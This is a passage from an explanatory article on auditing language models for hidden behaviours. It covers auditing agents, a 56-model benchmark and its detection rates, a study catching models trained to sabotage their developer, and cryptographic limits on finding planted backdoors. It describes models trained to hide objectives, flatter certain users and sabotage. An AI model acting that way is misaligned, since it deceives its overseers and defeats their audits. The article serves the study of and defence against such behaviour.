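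Access to the training data did help. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search engine that finds training documents by meaning were crucial. But the agent used the search alongside conversations with the model. Anthropic published an outline of one run, in which the agent spent about 100 turns talking to the model and cataloging its behavior, then five turns searching the data for the sources of that behavior. It then spent hundreds more turns testing other hypotheses and exploring other subjects.

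These results may not carry over to other models. Anthropic developed the agents on the same audit that it used to test them, and the hidden objective was artificial. Searching by meaning is also most useful when some documents clearly relate to the behavior, and none did for the sycophancy in Olmo 3. A small subset might also omit the documents that would have revealed the behavior.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring one country's interests or flattering the user. They gave an AI agent 13 different sets of tools, none of which could search the training data. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58% with the best additional tool, which had a second model write the openings of many texts for the target model to continue.

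Some of these tools work by getting the model to reproduce patterns from its training data. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in conversation with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the training method. An auditor without the training data can therefore sometimes get a useful clue from the model itself.

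How well this works depends on how the model was trained. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded most often (51.3%) on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and then had the weaker of two kinds of training to keep it secret. They succeeded least often (22.2%) on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger kind. Agents sometimes had a relevant clue but misread it. The study used Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, as the agent, so a more capable one might do better.

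An audit that misses so much is weak evidence that a behavior is absent. Suppose an auditor initially sees a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behavior. If the audit would detect the behavior 22.2% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 44%. With a detection rate of 58%, the chance would fall to about 30%.

Models that don't hide their behavior are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined five models. The pair identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage. With only three saboteurs, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence.

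Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant some behaviors that no efficient test will detect, however good the auditor's tools are. A record of training can help by limiting how the developer could have planted them. If every update follows from the declared data, the developer can't have secretly edited the weights during training or added undeclared text. But the behavior could still come from the starting weights, or from a few hundred documents in the declared data that nobody has read.
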